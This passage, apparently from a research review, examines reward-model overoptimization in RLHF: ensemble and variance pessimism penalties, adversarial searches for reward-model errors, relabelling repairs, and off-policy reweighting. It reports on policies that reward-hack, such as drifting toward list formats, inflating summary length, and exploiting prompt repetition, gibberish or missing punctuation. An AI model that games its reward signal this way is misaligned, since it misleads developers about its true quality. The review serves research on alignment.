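In two examples, the reward model overrated a wrong answer and underrated a correct one. The first, a long answer to a problem about laundry, halved the wrong person's load and gave 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The second was a short answer about rodents in a pet shop, which the penalty moved from 976th to first. A general tendency to overrate the unfamiliar wouldn't explain the second error, because that answer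 was typical as well as correct.

The experiment doesn't measure signed error on unselected answers, so it can't show whether the reward model tends to overestimate. It also doesn't count the correct answers that the penalty rejected. A gain of 9.6 points could mean that the penalty replaced a wrong answer with a right one on 10% of the problems and did the reverse on 0.4%, or that the figures were 20% and 10.4%. School arithmetic also favours the penalty, because an ordinary method usually reaches the right answer and an unusual method can't produce a better one.

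The paper's supporting theorem represents each answer as a list of features and assumes that the true reward depends only on features for which the reward model is accurate. Unfamiliar features affect the reward model's score but never make an answer better. Under this assumption, as N grows, the penalised choice gets almost all the value of the best available answer. The theorem doesn't apply if some unfamiliar features do make answers better, so it doesn't show how much value the penalty would lose in that case.

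### Ensembles

Earlier trials measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models instead of one. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. The researchers compared three rules that Hahami and colleagues later derived from a single formula: the average score, the lowest score and the variance penalty. They also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human judges.

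In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, the average score and both pessimistic rules gave a higher final gold reward than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward still rose and then fell under the average score, but it did not fall under either pessimistic rule.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced the fall in gold reward, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, and the policy ended up with a much lower gold reward. In this setup, penalising disagreement between reward models ruled out fewer good answers than a heavy KL penalty did.

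The five reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so they disagreed mainly because of chance differences in training. With noisy labels, their disagreement about a policy's answers grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on their average score, but only by about 20% when a variance penalty was added. The penalty therefore stopped the policy from exploiting one model's mistakes, but it couldn't correct for mistakes that all five made.

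In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such shared mistakes. They trained five base models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and sample of text. For each task, they built five reward models on each base model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two built on different base models chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

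Before using the minimum rule, Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. If one reward model adds 10 points to every answer to a prompt, the lowest score will nearly always come from another model, and the first model will have almost no effect on the result. They therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores of the two answers in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

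In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by a single reward model above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models built on the same base model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different base models raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average seldom did better than the average alone, and using the lowest of the five scores generally did worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, which applies no pessimism penalty.

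Reinforcement learning exposed errors that the whole ensemble shared. In one task, about 8% of the answers in the comparison data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarising task, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. The networks had all extended the trend in the same direction.

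Agreement among the reward models in an ensemble can therefore be misleading. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

These shared errors are the strongest sign in the ensemble trials that reward models tend to overestimate for reasons beyond chance errors in a single network. But a policy seeking high scores found these errors, and it would have avoided any style that all the networks underrated.

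Disagreement is also a poor predictor of the quality of ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold model's scores. For answers from an ordinary policy, the correlation was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement would have added little but noise.

For answers that a search had selected to get undeservedly high scores from the first reward model, the correlation was −0.70. The search method explains part of that result, because it looked for answers that the first model scored high and the second scored low. The first model's scores were all fairly high, so more disagreement mostly meant a lower score from the second model, whose scores the search had not inflated.

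### When there is more data

A penalty for uncertainty should matter less as data accumulate. If single observations of an option's value have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 4 independent observations has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of 400 has a standard deviation of 0.05. A penalty of one standard deviation of the average would therefore shrink from 0.5 to 0.05.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) applied this kind of penalty to the estimated long-term value of each action in offline reinforcement learning. The gain from the penalty, measured by removing it, shrank from 0.053 to 0.004 as the data grew.

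The shrinking gain is consistent with errors caused by scarce data, but it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, because the penalty would shrink either way. Guo's method also considers only actions that the recorded behaviour supports, so the penalty was never tested on wholly unfamiliar actions, good or bad. The result is more relevant to someone who can keep collecting examples of unusual answers than to someone deciding about Mars.

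### Does early caution make later training worse?

A developer can also be cautious by keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour before training it on a reward model's scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reported that this worsened later reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without a matching improvement in true reward. The researchers trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference data, with a light, medium or heavy penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version on the average score of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K.

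The damage measure was 31.1 with the light penalty, 43.0 with the medium one and 145.8 with the heavy one. This gives a perfect rank correlation of 1.0, but with only three settings, chance would produce this order one time in six even if the penalty made no difference.

The measure is also hard to interpret. The researchers divided the reward models' score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and added up only the positive differences. Most of the differences were negative, which on this scale means the score was too low compared with accuracy, yet the paper describes this as overestimation. With the light penalty, the difference reached about −3 million at one point, presumably because one of the starting values was close to zero.

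Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution makes a policy's answers less varied and so makes the reward models easier to exploit. But their measure of variety barely differed between the three versions. The most cautious version's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, though the reward models' scores for those answers differed more from one another. The second-stage penalty for moving away rose with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of early caution.

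This is weak evidence that early caution causes reward hacking. It doesn't test pessimism penalties, because all three versions trained on the plain average score, with nothing subtracted for uncertainty.

### Finding and relabelling bad answers

Some methods, including the conservative reward models described earlier, try to correct the reward model's errors instead of subtracting a penalty for them. BSPO, by contrast, did not change the scores.

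Bukharin and colleagues searched for errors in reward models so that they could correct them. They trained a second policy to write answers that one reward model scored above the average for ordinary answers and another scored as low as possible. People agreed that the resulting answers were worse than the ordinary ones in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation.

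To repair a reward model, the researchers took about 1,000 such answers, paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the process once. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they got worse. In the test with a gold model, their best results were only slightly better than those from ordinary training. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore gain little from the repair, but developers usually can't see the true reward during training. The whole process took three times as much computation.

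The search was only for overestimates, so its success doesn't show that they are more common than underestimates. A reverse search could look for answers that people like but the reward model scores low. The original search also needs a second reward model that doesn't make the same error, so it would miss errors shared by a whole ensemble, like the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

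The repair can also penalise good answers, because nobody checks the new labels. If the first reward model correctly gives an excellent but unusual answer a high score and the second gives it a very low one, the method labels that answer as worse and trains the new reward model to give similar answers low scores. In the test with a gold model, about 93% of the attacks on training prompts scored far below ordinary answers, so such mistakes were probably rare there. Adding many more than 1,000 of these pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

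### Reweighting the comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a repair that needs no new answers or labels. A reward model with limited capacity can't fit every comparison perfectly, so it has to compromise. At first it should give priority to the answers the starting policy writes. As the policy changes, it should give priority to the answers the new policy is likely to write. The method therefore multiplies the loss on each training pair by

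weight = [p_new(chosen) × p_new(rejected)] / [p_start(chosen) × p_start(rejected)]

where p_new and p_start are an answer's probabilities under the current policy and the starting policy. If the policy is now ten times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair has a weight of 20. The developer retrains the reward model with these weights, continues training the policy and then repeats the process.

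Unlike a pessimism penalty, this correction can raise or lower a score. It lowers an unusual answer's score only if the comparisons that now matter most suggest a lower one. But it can't supply information the comparisons lack, so it does little to correct scores for answers unlike any in the comparisons.

A 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time with the full method, as judged by a gold model. In a separate experiment, where GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

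The reweighting may not account for most of the result. Weights for whole texts can be enormous, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into about 1.02. They also changed the KL penalty to measure divergence from the previous round's policy instead of from the starting model.

They tested that change separately, with a single run of each version. Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without changing the reward model. Reducing the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

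The starting policy had also written the answers in the comparison data, so moving away from it meant moving away from the reward model's training data. The fixed KL penalty had apparently kept the policy from giving answers that were less familiar to the reward model but that the gold model scored higher.
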